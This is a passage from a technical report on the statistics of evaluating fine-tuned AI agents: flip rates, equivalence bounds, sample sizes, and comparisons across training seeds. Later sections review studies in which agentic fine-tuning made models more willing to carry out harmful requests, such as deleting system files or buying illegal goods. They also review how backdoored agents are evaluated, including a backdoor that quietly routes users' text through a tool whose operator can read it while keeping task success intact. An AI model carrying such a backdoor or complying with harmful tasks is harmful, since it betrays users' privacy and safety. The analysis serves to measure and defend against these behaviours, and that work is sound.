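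Many flips are random, so a task lost after fine-tuning does not necessarily reflect a lost ability. If an agent has a chance x of completing a task, two runs disagree on it with probability 2x(1 − x). Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between the scores of identical runs on 500 tasks. That implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22% of tasks. The WebArena-Lite runs disagreed on 20.6%, so random variation could account for all of the disagreement. Running the original model twice directly measures how many flips to expect without fine-tuning.

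### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A fine-tuned model may have lost performance even if its score does not differ significantly from the original's, because almost no difference is significant on a small test. Researchers nonetheless often conclude from such a result that the model kept its performance. Suppose that on a test of 16 tasks, an agent fails five it solved before fine-tuning and solves no new ones. Its success rate has fallen by 31 points, but the p-value is 0.06, so the drop is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

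Small benchmarks are often the held-out ones, where damage from fine-tuning is most likely to show. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the McNemar test to its main benchmarks but not to those furthest from its training data, because they have too few questions. It is therefore unclear whether the model got worse on them.

Singh measured how common this situation is in published results for compressed models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Of 1,707 comparisons with the original model, about 71% were inconclusive, meaning they showed neither a significant difference nor that the two models were within two points of each other. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had done no real harm. None was based on a limit set in advance for how much harm would count.

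Such a limit turns the claim into one that a test can support. The evaluator first fixes the acceptable drop, which is the largest fall in success rate that still counts as keeping performance. The starting assumption is then that the agent has become unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out. To do so, the evaluator calculates a lower bound for the change in success rate. With n tasks, g gained and l lost, it is approximately

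lower bound = (g − l)/n − 1.645 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

If the true change is exactly at the edge of what is acceptable, the lower bound will wrongly clear that edge only about 5% of the time. The agent passes if the bound is above minus the acceptable drop. Swapping the gains and losses in the WebArena-Lite example shows how this differs from the p-value:

| | 20 gained, 14 lost | 14 gained, 20 lost |
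|---|---|---|
| Change in success rate | +3.6 points | −3.6 points |
| p-value | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lower bound | −2.2 points | −9.4 points |
| Result with an acceptable drop of 5 points | Kept its performance | Not shown |

The p-value doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The second agent may be no worse than before, or it may have lost nine points, and 165 tasks are too few to determine which.

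Scores can also differ significantly but still be close enough to treat as equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different scores in the two languages. The paper counts the two versions as equivalent in practice because the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the limit of ten.

The formula for the lower bound is unreliable when few tasks flip between pass and fail. If two models get the same result on all 40 tasks, it gives a bound of zero, although the true drop in success rate could still be about seven percentage points. This matters for regression tests, where the original model passes nearly every task.

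### How many tasks the test needs

If fine-tuning changed nothing overall, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks that flip. The agent passes when the observed change plus the acceptable drop is more than 1.645 standard errors. If the true change is zero, the observed change is no worse than 0.842 standard errors below zero 80% of the time. So the acceptable drop has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

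number of tasks ≈ 6.2 × share of tasks that flip / (acceptable drop)²

If 20.6% of tasks change between success and failure, as in WebArena-Lite, the evaluator needs about 510 tasks to give an undamaged agent an 80% chance of passing when the acceptable drop is five points, and about 1,400 when it is three points. Halving the acceptable drop quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Singh uses the same formula for a stricter claim, that two models differ by no more than the limit in either direction. The factor of 6.2 is too low for that claim, because the result has to clear a limit on both sides and has only about a 60% chance of passing. The factor should be 8.6.

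Turned around, the formula gives the smallest acceptable drop that a benchmark can test with one attempt per task. These figures assume that 20.6% of tasks flip on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest acceptable drop |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 14 points |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5 points |
| WebArena | 812 | 4 points |

The share of tasks that flip varies. In the WebArena-Lite runs with a limit of 15 steps, only 13 of 165 tasks flipped (7.9%). At that rate, detecting a five-point drop would require only about 195 tasks. A benchmark's difficulty is not a reliable predictor of this share. Singh found that compressed models flipped on 14% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on 4.8% in the much harder GPQA. A small pilot run is the best way to estimate the share. If there is no pilot run, *Measuring all the noises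 of LLM Evals* gives a rule of thumb that, for most benchmarks and pairs of models, the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For the WebArena-Lite runs this gives 23%, close to the actual 20.6%.

All these numbers assume that the true drop is zero. If fine-tuning lowered the true success rate by two points and the acceptable drop is five, the test has to detect a gap of three points instead of five, which takes about 1,400 tasks instead of 510. If fine-tuning raised the true success rate, the test needs fewer than 510.

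### What repeated attempts save

Few agent benchmarks have 510 tasks, but an evaluator can run each task several times. Repeated runs reduce the error from random variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Fine-tuning may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so the measured change depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

For two closely related models, the first source is much larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* examined two training runs from the same starting weights on SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from single attempts. Between different finished models on a set of maths problems, it was typically less than half. Applying both ratios to the example above gives the number of tasks needed for an acceptable drop of five points:

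| Attempts per task by each model | Tasks needed if the ratio is 1/6 | Tasks needed if the ratio is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 510 |
| 3 | 180 | 240 |
| 5 | 110 | 180 |
| 10 | 60 | 140 |

With the lower ratio, attempting 110 tasks five times each takes about as much computing as attempting 510 tasks once each, and requires writing and checking far fewer tasks. Repeating tasks uses computing less efficiently with the higher ratio, but may still be the only option. Fine-tuning that makes an agent much worse at one kind of task and better at another would raise the ratio, so the lower ratio is not a safe assumption for an agent with narrow training.

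When each task has several attempts, the sign test no longer applies, so for each task the evaluator subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded before fine-tuning from the share that succeeded after. An agent that succeeded in four of five attempts before and three of five after has a difference of −0.2 on that task. The lower bound is the average difference minus 1.645 times its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

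### Setting the acceptable drop

The acceptable drop in success rate should depend on the consequences of a failure. If an agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day, a drop of five percentage points means 50 more failures a day, and someone who knows their consequences can judge whether that is tolerable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also recommends basing the limit on a real requirement, such as a service agreement, rather than a round number.

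Researchers often set the largest acceptable drop in score according to what they can measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because that is the smallest difference its 2,000 test items can detect, and advises a smaller limit where a wrong action would have serious consequences. This is a reasonable way to plan an experiment, but it doesn't establish whether a loss within the limit would matter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task, the same method would mean accepting a drop of 14 points.

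The limit on how far the success rate may drop also has to suit the original model's score. Under a five-point limit, a model that scored 60% can fall only to 55%, but one that scored 5% can fall to zero and still pass. For low scores, it is better to express the limit as a fraction of the original success rate. Developers who fine-tune repeatedly should compare each version with the first model. If each of five versions scores three points lower than the one before, each drop may be acceptable, but the total loss is 15 points.

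Choosing the limit after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because there is always some limit that the agent passes. *PRISM* (2026) reports that its results fall within seven points, a limit that a reviewer suggested, and properly labels the analysis exploratory because the results were already known. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a limit of five points beforehand and applied it to 635 test items. One cheaper model passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while another would have needed a limit of 12 points. A third comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6, failed at five points but would have passed at seven, and the paper does not claim a match.

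### When an average hides a collapse

Evaluators who test on several suites often report the average, which can hide a serious loss on one of them. Across the four AgentBench environments described earlier, the average success rate of Zhang and colleagues' database-trained model rose from 29.6% to 35.9%, even though its success rate on the household chores fell sharply. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three suites of 132, 66 and 124 tasks with equal weight. The company also publishes the score for each suite, and readers need at least that much detail.

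Kübler and colleagues propose a test for this problem. For each suite, they calculate how far the split between gains and losses is from even:

z = (tasks lost − tasks gained) / √(tasks lost + tasks gained)

The worst-suite test uses the largest z among the suites. The largest of several numbers tends to be high even by chance, so the test simulates thousands of sets of coin tosses to estimate how often chance alone produces a z as large. In one experiment, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B had lost only 0.11 points across all the questions. The pooled test found no significant loss (p = 0.21), but the worst-suite test gave a p-value of 0.014.

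That test detects damage. To show that performance was kept, the agent should pass a separate test on each suite showing that its drop is acceptably small. An undamaged agent with an 80% chance of passing each of four such tests has only about a 41% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% takes about 70% more tasks in each suite. An evaluator who can't run that many tasks can still report the lower bound for each suite, so readers can see where a large loss remains possible.

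### Judging one model or a training method

Everything so far concerns one fine-tuned model, which is the right thing to test if a company plans to release that model. A paper usually makes a broader claim, such as that a fine-tuning method preserves performance, and one model is only a single sample of what that method produces.

Fine-tuning involves chance. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of one of the thin matrices. Jarmak cites a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times and found that changing only the seed produced substantially different results. Singh found a similar effect in compression, where the software adjusts the model using a random sample of text. Changing the sample reversed which of two compression methods did better in five of eight comparisons.

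Suppose a model completes 60% of tasks, and a researcher fine-tunes it five times with different seeds. The five resulting models complete 61%, 58%, 63%, 49% and 60%. Training only one of them could have shown anything from a gain of three points to a loss of 11. The average is 58.2%, a drop of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 2.13 instead of 1.645, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The lower bound on the change is therefore a drop of seven points. More tasks or attempts would barely raise this bound, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs.

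A benign-only control also needs several seeds. If the researcher trains only one backdoored agent and one control, a difference of a few points between them may be due to the seeds and not the backdoor. Training backdoored and control agents in pairs, with the same seed and as far as possible the same order of examples, removes some of this variation. The researcher can then calculate the difference within each pair and treat the pairs as the sample.

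## What task-success tests have shown about fine-tuned agents

Fine-tuning on agent trajectories usually raises the success rate on the kinds of tasks in the training data, often by tens of percentage points. Its effect on other tasks, or on the same tasks with a slightly different interface, is much less predictable.

### AgentTuning and its training data

The first attempt to train a general agent on trajectories from several kinds of task was by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*. Their data set, AgentInstruct, covers six of AgentBench's eight environments, and researchers still use it, including in studies of backdoors. It contains 1,866 trajectories:

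| Task | Trajectories | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 336 | 13.5 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 351 | 3.7 |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 122 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 324 | 6.0 |
| Operating system | 195 | 3.9 |
| Database | 538 | 2.1 |

GPT-4 produced most of the trajectories in AgentInstruct, and a filter kept only those with a full score, except in Mind2Web, where a score of two thirds was enough. A small model trained on the unfiltered trajectories did clearly worse on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But for the 360 database trajectories that came from BIRD questions, the filter compared GPT-4's answers with BIRD's reference queries, many of which are wrong. Models trained on AgentInstruct therefore probably learn some of the annotators' mistakes.

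Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, to make AgentLM. They weighted the training mix 20% to agent trajectories and 80% to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, because this ratio gave the 7B model its best score on the held-out tasks. Those tasks therefore influenced the training, so the scores on them are probably a little too high.

On the held-in tasks the gains were enormous. The 7B model went from 2% to 84% on the household chores, and the 70B model from 9.3% to 37.7% on the database tasks. The six held-out benchmarks included WebArena, simulated science experiments and questions that require searching Wikipedia. To combine them, Zeng and colleagues scaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 1. They also trained models on the conversations alone and on the trajectories alone, which gives these combined held-out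 scores:

| Model | Original | Conversations only | Trajectories only | Both (AgentLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, training on the conversations alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Anyone who compared AgentLM only with the original Llama 2 would have attributed that improvement to the trajectories. Training on the trajectories alone made the smaller models much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Adding the trajectories to the conversations greatly improved only the 70B model.

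Transfer to the held-out tasks was also uneven, which the combined score does not show. More than half of the 7B model's held-out gain came from MiniWoB++, a set of very simple browser tasks, where its success rate rose from zero to 28.9%. On WebArena, its success rate fell from 1.23% to 0.74%, or from about ten of the 812 tasks to six.

Zeng and colleagues tested AgentLM on knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation, and concluded that it kept its general abilities. This is roughly true of the 7B and 70B models, whose combined scores changed by about 1%. The 13B model's combined score fell by 7%, and its score on school maths problems dropped from 37.5% to 32.4%.

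### Better at the trained tasks, worse at others

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, repeated this kind of comparison with a newer model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it on two existing collections of trajectories, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, and on a new one of their own. An asterisk marks tasks from an environment that was in the training data:

| Training | Household chores | BabyAI (grid world) | SciWorld (science experiments) | PDDL (planning puzzles) | Jericho (text adventures) |
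|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction training | 22.4% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2%* | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| AgentGym | 61.9%* | 47.3%* | 18.9%* | 1.7% | 0% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |

The model trained on Agent-FLAN had three times the success rate of Meta's version on the household chores, but it scored lower on three of the other four tests and the same on the last. This doesn't prove that training on the trajectories lowered the scores. Fu and colleagues started from the raw Llama 3 model, before Meta's instruction training, so the first row doesn't show how the other models performed before fine-tuning. Their low scores may partly reflect the lack of instruction training.

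The trajectories are better evidence of overfitting. In the science environment, the Agent-FLAN model tried to visit a drawer and a countertop, which exist in the household simulation but not there. In a text adventure, it kept repeating a command that had already failed.

AgentRefine's trajectories deliberately include mistakes followed by corrections. The training loss excludes the mistaken steps, so the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, Fu and colleagues also trained a model on a second data set, generated without any mistakes or corrections. That model did about as well on the household chores (49.3% against 48.5%) but worse on the planning puzzles (11.7% against 21.7%). The scores suggest that there were only 60 puzzles, which makes the difference about six puzzles, but the model also did worse on BabyAI and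 SciWorld.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent narrower, as it did with the database-trained model of Zhang and colleagues.

### When the website changes

A company that fine-tunes an agent for one website will want to know whether it still works after a redesign. Ishmam and Marino tested this with the six interfaces in TIMEWARP, where version 1 imitates the early web, version 5 imitates a modern site and version 6 has a minimal design. They trained Qwen-3 4B on successful trajectories from a stronger agent and tested it on new goals:

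| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 raised the success rate on version 1 by only one point and halved it on version 5. With about 100 test goals, the drop on version 5 is only about nine tasks, but each figure is an average of three runs and the scores fall steadily from version 1 to version 5. An evaluator who tested only on version 1 would have seen no harm from the fine-tuning.

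Training on five versions raised the success rate on every version, including version 6, which the model had not seen. Some of this improvement may come from having more data, since five versions supply about five times as many trajectories as one.

Fine-tuning on a single version can still help on other versions if the original model completes almost no tasks. Llama-3.1 8B completed about 1% of the tasks or fewer before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on version 1, it completed 18.1% on that version and 7.1% on version 5.

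The contents of the trajectories mattered as much as the number of designs. When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on all six versions to imitate only the stronger agent's actions, its average success rate fell from 20.4% to 18.5%. When they also included the agent's reasoning, plans and notes, it rose to 37.7%. At least some of the benefit carried over to another benchmark, WebArena-Lite, where models trained on these fuller trajectories also did better than models trained on actions alone.

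Agents can also memorize where things are. *Align While Search* (2025) describes a trained household agent that had to find objects that had been moved within homes with a familiar layout. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training.

### When the commands get new names

Fu and colleagues made an even smaller change to the household chores, keeping the tasks and the environment and rewording only the commands, in five ways. The Agent-FLAN model's success rate fell from 67.2% to between 1.5% and 52.2%, with an average of 31%. Meta's version stayed at about 21%, compared with 22.4% before, so the Agent-FLAN model's lead shrank from 45 points to about ten. AgentRefine's success rate rose slightly, from 44.8% to an average of 49%. *AgentRM* (2025) reports almost identical drops for the same two older collections, so its results probably come from the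 same experiment and are not independent confirmation.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym. It replaced the command names, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. Each command kept a full description of what it does, so an agent that reads its instructions should be able to adapt.

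The fine-tuned agent AgentLM-13B's score on WebShop fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, improved from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. Synonyms are the fairer test because symbols can also hurt models without this fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols but only to 34.2 with synonyms.

In one shopping-task trajectory, the command for pressing a button had been changed from `click` to `press`, but the fine-tuned agent kept using `click` even after the environment listed the valid commands. Models that had not been fine-tuned almost never used the old names.

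AgentLM is an old model, and newer ones coped much better. Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on AgentGym's trajectories and tested it before and after. The last column averages the results with synonyms and symbols:

| Environment | Original names, before → after | New names, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 → 88.9 | 9.6 → 82.9 |
| SciWorld | 54.6 → 81.2 | 50.8 → 60.0 |
| Household chores | 50.5 → 55.0 | 47.0 → 40.0 |
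| Maze | 100 → 32 | 100 → 22 |
| Wordle | 100 → 32 | 98 → 26 |

Over 90% of the gain on WebShop remained after the renaming, compared with about a third on SciWorld. On the household chores, a small gain became a loss. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-8B in these three environments.

The results for the maze and the word game Wordle are the most worrying, and renaming does little to explain them. The original model solved every task, and the fine-tuned one solved a third. Imitation may have lowered a strong model's performance towards the level of its examples, but the experiment doesn't test this.

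Gu and colleagues also measured which names an agent prefers when both work. For each task, they count how often the agent uses the old and new names, and then calculate

interface reliance = exp(average over tasks of log((old-name calls + 1) / (new-name calls + 1)))

A value of 1 means no preference between the old and new names. AgentLM-13B's value on the household chores was 15.5, which is what an agent would get if it used the old names 30 times and the new ones once in every task (31/2). But its value on WebShop was exactly 1.00, even though renaming had reduced its task score there to almost zero. So this measure can't replace a test with only the new names.

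The length of training also matters. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data, its database score with the original names rose early on, while its score with new names fell before recovering later. Someone who stopped training at the first good result on the ordinary benchmark could have picked one of the most brittle versions of the model.

### Learning the format or learning the task

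Fine-tuning teaches an agent both the task and the benchmark's conventions, such as command names, the punctuation around them and how to submit an answer. Learning either raises the success rate.

Much of AgentLM's gain probably came from learning the conventions, such as how to issue a valid command. All three original Llama 2 models scored 0.0 on the knowledge-graph tasks, and Zeng and colleagues found that invalid actions and endless repetition caused many of the failures in the three environments they examined. They suggest that the models already had some ability as agents and that training activated it. This kind of gain is useful, because an agent needs to issue valid commands to do anything, but it may disappear in a different harness. AgentLM-7B completed 84% of the household chores in Zeng and colleagues' tests but 5% in Gu and colleagues', though both used the original command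 names. The later test seems to have used only 20 chores, but the gap is far too large to be chance, so something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt, must have been different.

Renaming the commands removes only part of the format. Qwen3-14B's gain on WebShop, from 9.6 to 88.9, persisted after the renaming, which seems to show that the model got better at the shopping task itself, but the starting score is suspiciously low for a model that solves every maze. GPT-3.5 scored 46 on AgentBench's version of WebShop and only 15.1 on AgentGym's, so AgentGym's version may have some other convention that untrained models miss. Learning that convention would raise the score with either set of command names.

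A more direct approach is to help the original model with the format, by adding worked examples to its prompt or letting the harness accept slightly malformed commands, and see how much of the gap closes. Prompts can also raise scores without any training. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* reports that an untrained Qwen3.5 9B completed 23 of 165 tasks (13.9%), and 31 (18.8%) when the harness also made it analyse each action and keep notes on its progress. If a fine-tuned agent beats a plainly prompted original by five points, a better prompt might have produced the same gain.

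The evaluator can also rearrange the prompt for both models. If the fine-tuned model's lead depends on one layout, it has learned that layout. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) varies the prompt by putting the goal before or after the list of possible actions, or by enclosing each part in tags.

A control fine-tuned on trajectories in the same format but from unrelated tasks would best show how much of an agent's improvement comes from learning the format. If the control gained 15 points and the agent being evaluated gained 20, format would account for most of the improvement. The conversations-only models in *AgentTuning* can't serve as this control because ordinary conversations contain no agent commands.

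### Task success and harmful requests

Fine-tuning can also change an agent in ways that ordinary tasks will not show. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (AAAI, 2026), Hahm, Min and colleagues trained models on harmless trajectories and tested whether the models became more likely to carry out harmful requests.

They used one data set of web trajectories and another, CodeActInstruct, in which the agent acts by writing Python code. Three open models received each kind of training separately, and two commercial models received only the code training. For ordinary tasks, Hahm and colleagues used WebArena-Lite and MINT-ALFWorld, a version of the household chores in which the agent writes code. For harmful ones, they used RedCode-Exec, which asks for dangerous code such as a script that deletes system files, and their own benchmark, WebDojo, which asks for things like buying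 illegal goods or posting abuse on imitation websites. The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes:

| Training | Model | Task success | Attack success | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.8% |
| Web | GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.5% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Web | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
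| Code | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Code | GLM-4-9B-Chat | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

In the introduction to their paper, Hahm, Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised Llama's success on web tasks by 20.0 percentage points and its attack success by 38.09 points. Task success rose from 4 to 37 of 165 tasks, a ninefold increase. The 38.09-point figure comes from the 2025 preprint, where attack success rose from 15 to 39 of 63 harmful tasks. The published results table has different numbers and shows a 31.5-point rise in attack success.

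Attack success rose in all eight rows, but this doesn't always mean that the model became less likely to refuse harmful tasks. An agent that can barely use a website can't complete a harmful task there, such as buying something illegal, even if it doesn't refuse. WebDojo uses the same set of actions as the web training data, so the training would make an agent better at WebDojo's harmful tasks even if it refused them just as often as before.

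The refusal rates help separate the effects of greater competence and fewer refusals. GLM refused 4.1% of the harmful web tasks both before and after training, so its 34-point rise seems to come entirely from greater competence. Qwen refused more often after training and still completed more harmful tasks. Llama's percentages are consistent with a set of 73 tasks, which would mean it completed 23 more and refused 14 fewer after training, so fewer refusals could explain about 60% of its increase. WebDojo also has a set of similar but harmless tasks, and comparing the models on those before and after training would show how much their competence improved.

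The evidence of a real loss of safety is stronger for code, where all five models refused less often after training, although GPT-4o-mini and Qwen changed only slightly. The clearest case is Llama, whose success rate on ordinary tasks stayed the same while its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points. An evaluator who measured only success on ordinary tasks would have concluded that the training had changed nothing.

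Hahm and colleagues detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so they would miss refusals worded differently. They also prompt the web agents to try not to reject the user's demands, which may have kept refusals low from the start. Their paper gives two different success rates on the household tasks for what appears to be the same fine-tuned Llama agent, 71.8% in one table and 84.3% in another.

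PING, a remedy tested on fine-tuned agents that carry out harmful tasks, inserts a sentence at the start of the agent's response without changing the model's weights. The sentence might, for example, commit the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. Another language model writes candidate sentences, and an automatic search keeps those that lead the agent to refuse harmful tasks but not harmless ones.

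Task-success tests are essential for judging a remedy like this. Simply starting every response with "I can't" made the Llama web agent refuse every harmful task in WebDojo, but cut its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 points on the web and 44.6 points in code, and lowered task success by an average of 1.8 points in each. In the preprint's results for code, task success fell by 4.8 points for Gemini and 3.2 each for Llama and Qwen, but rose by 1.6 for GLM and 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

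Each of those code results is based on 124 tasks, so Gemini's loss is six tasks. If tasks flip between success and failure as often as in the WebArena-Lite runs, a test of that size can only rule out drops of about ten points or more. PING could therefore reduce any one model's task success by several points more than measured. Even with PING, the Llama code agent refused only 35.6% of the harmful tasks.

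## How the clean performance of backdoored agents is measured, and what was found

Harmless training unintentionally made Hahm and colleagues' agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. Backdoor researchers implant a harmful behaviour deliberately, and they usually claim that the agent otherwise works as well as before. They report the attack success rate on tasks with the trigger, and the false trigger rate and clean performance on tasks without it.

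Clean performance is the hardest of the three to measure. If the implanted behaviour appears in all 20 triggered runs, its true rate is very likely above 86%, so a small test is enough. But an agent that completes 12 of 20 ordinary tasks could have a true success rate from 39% to 78%. A researcher has to compare two such rates to claim that the agent kept its performance, which takes even more tasks.

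Five studies illustrate how researchers measure the clean performance of backdoored agents. In two early studies, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in *BadAgent*, fine-tuned small open models on AgentInstruct, the data set used to train AgentLM. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, put the backdoor in the agent's prompt and left the weights unchanged. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, built backdoored agents to test ReAgent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against its stated plan and the user's request. The newest study, by Huang and colleagues (August 2026), uses AgentDyn's suites to examine how further fine-tuning affects a backdoor.

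### What counts as normal performance

*BadAgent* reports the share of correct steps (the "follow step ratio"), not the number of tasks its agents completed. On shell tasks, AgentLM-7B scored 66.8% before the backdoor training. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model of the same size on the same data set, and it completed 11.1% of AgentBench's shell tasks. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks and harnesses differ. Still, an agent that completes so few tasks could lose half of its successes with hardly any change in its step ratio.

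In *Agent Security Bench*, a task counts as done if the agent calls all the tools on a list. For example, a system administrator's agent is asked to find and patch vulnerabilities in outdated software, and it passes if it calls a monitoring tool and then an update tool. Both tools are simulations that take no parameters and always return the same success message, so the agent can't patch the wrong machine or misread a result. This tests only whether the agent chooses the right tools, and it would miss most of the ways a backdoor could make the agent worse at using them.

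The benchmark has two scores for harmless conditions. "Performance under no attack" is the share of tasks that the ordinary agent completes, and "benign performance" is the same share for the backdoored agent. The main text defines benign performance as success when the trigger is absent, which is clean performance in the usual sense. But an appendix defines it as success on the original tasks when the trigger is present. The results are given without a note on which definition they use.

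For WebShop, Yang and colleagues report the average reward, which can stay level while an agent makes fewer correct purchases. Li and colleagues call their WebShop figures success rates, but these are probably average rewards too. Their agents, some with only seven or eight billion parameters, scored between 58% and 69%, while GPT-5's success rate on AgentRL's version of WebShop was 33.7%. Their clean version of GPT-3.5 scored 68.9%, close to the average reward of 64.1 that a model from the same family received in AgentBench.

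Yang and colleagues also use a "pass rate", which they describe as the percentage of instructions the agent successfully completed. On one set of 100 shopping tasks with the trigger, a backdoored agent had a pass rate of 94% but an average reward of 48 out of 100. If 94% of its purchases had been fully correct, its average reward would have been at least 94, so a "pass" must mean something weaker, perhaps that the agent finished by buying something.

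Yang and colleagues also measured the pass rate of an agent whose backdoor leaves the final answer correct. The agent could choose from several translation tools, and the backdoor made it prefer one. Its pass rate was similar to a clean agent's on both 100 translation requests and 100 other requests. The user still gets a good translation, but the operator of the preferred tool can read the text.

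No check of the outcome can detect this change, because the outcome is correct. Yang and colleagues found it by counting tool calls in the trajectories. They measured how often the agent used only the preferred tool and how often it used that tool at least once. The second count is the relevant one for eavesdropping, since one call is enough to expose the text. This kind of backdoor is designed to preserve task success, so preserved task success is no evidence that the agent behaves normally.

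### How many tasks the scores rest on

*BadAgent* gives no test-set sizes, but its percentages suggest them. Attack success on the shell tasks is always a multiple of 5%, which fits a test set of 20. The attack success rates on WebShop include 94.4%, 97.2% and 91.7%, which are 34, 35 and 33 out of 36. On Mind2Web, clean scores of 69.2%, 76.9% and 92.3% are 9, 10 and 12 out of 13.

These sizes also fit Wang and colleagues' split of the data, which used 80% of the trajectories for each kind of task for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Rounded up, a tenth of AgentInstruct's 195 shell, 351 shopping and 122 Mind2Web trajectories is 20, 36 and 13. However, a few Mind2Web figures for triggered tasks, such as an attack success rate of 91.4%, are not possible with 13 items.

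All three original models had a clean score of 69.2% on the 13 Mind2Web items, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 87%. Two of the six backdoored versions scored 92.3%, a gain of three items. Even if a backdoored agent lost none of the items that the original got right, a gain of three has a p-value of 0.25. In another experiment, a backdoored ChatGLM3-6B (an open Chinese model) scored 53.8%, two items below the original, which is equally weak evidence of harm.

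Wang and colleagues say that they averaged five runs, but the five runs behind each clean Mind2Web score apparently gave the same result, so repeating them added no information. Every clean Mind2Web score in the paper is a multiple of 1/13, whereas the average of five runs that differed on 13 items would usually fall between two such multiples.

Two of the three models may already have been trained on the test items. Both were versions of AgentLM, which Zeng and colleagues had trained on AgentInstruct, the data set from which Wang and colleagues took their test items. Wang and colleagues don't mention excluding the trajectories used to train AgentLM. Unless they did, its scores partly measure memory, both before and after the backdoor training.

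One result in *BadAgent* does look like a real loss. ChatGLM3-6B got every step right on WebShop before the backdoor training, then scored 86.4% with one training variant and 99.1% with the other. If there were 36 shopping trajectories, at least five got worse with the first variant, and none could improve on the original 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random variation explains the score changes in both directions, which is plausible for most of them but not very convincing for this one.

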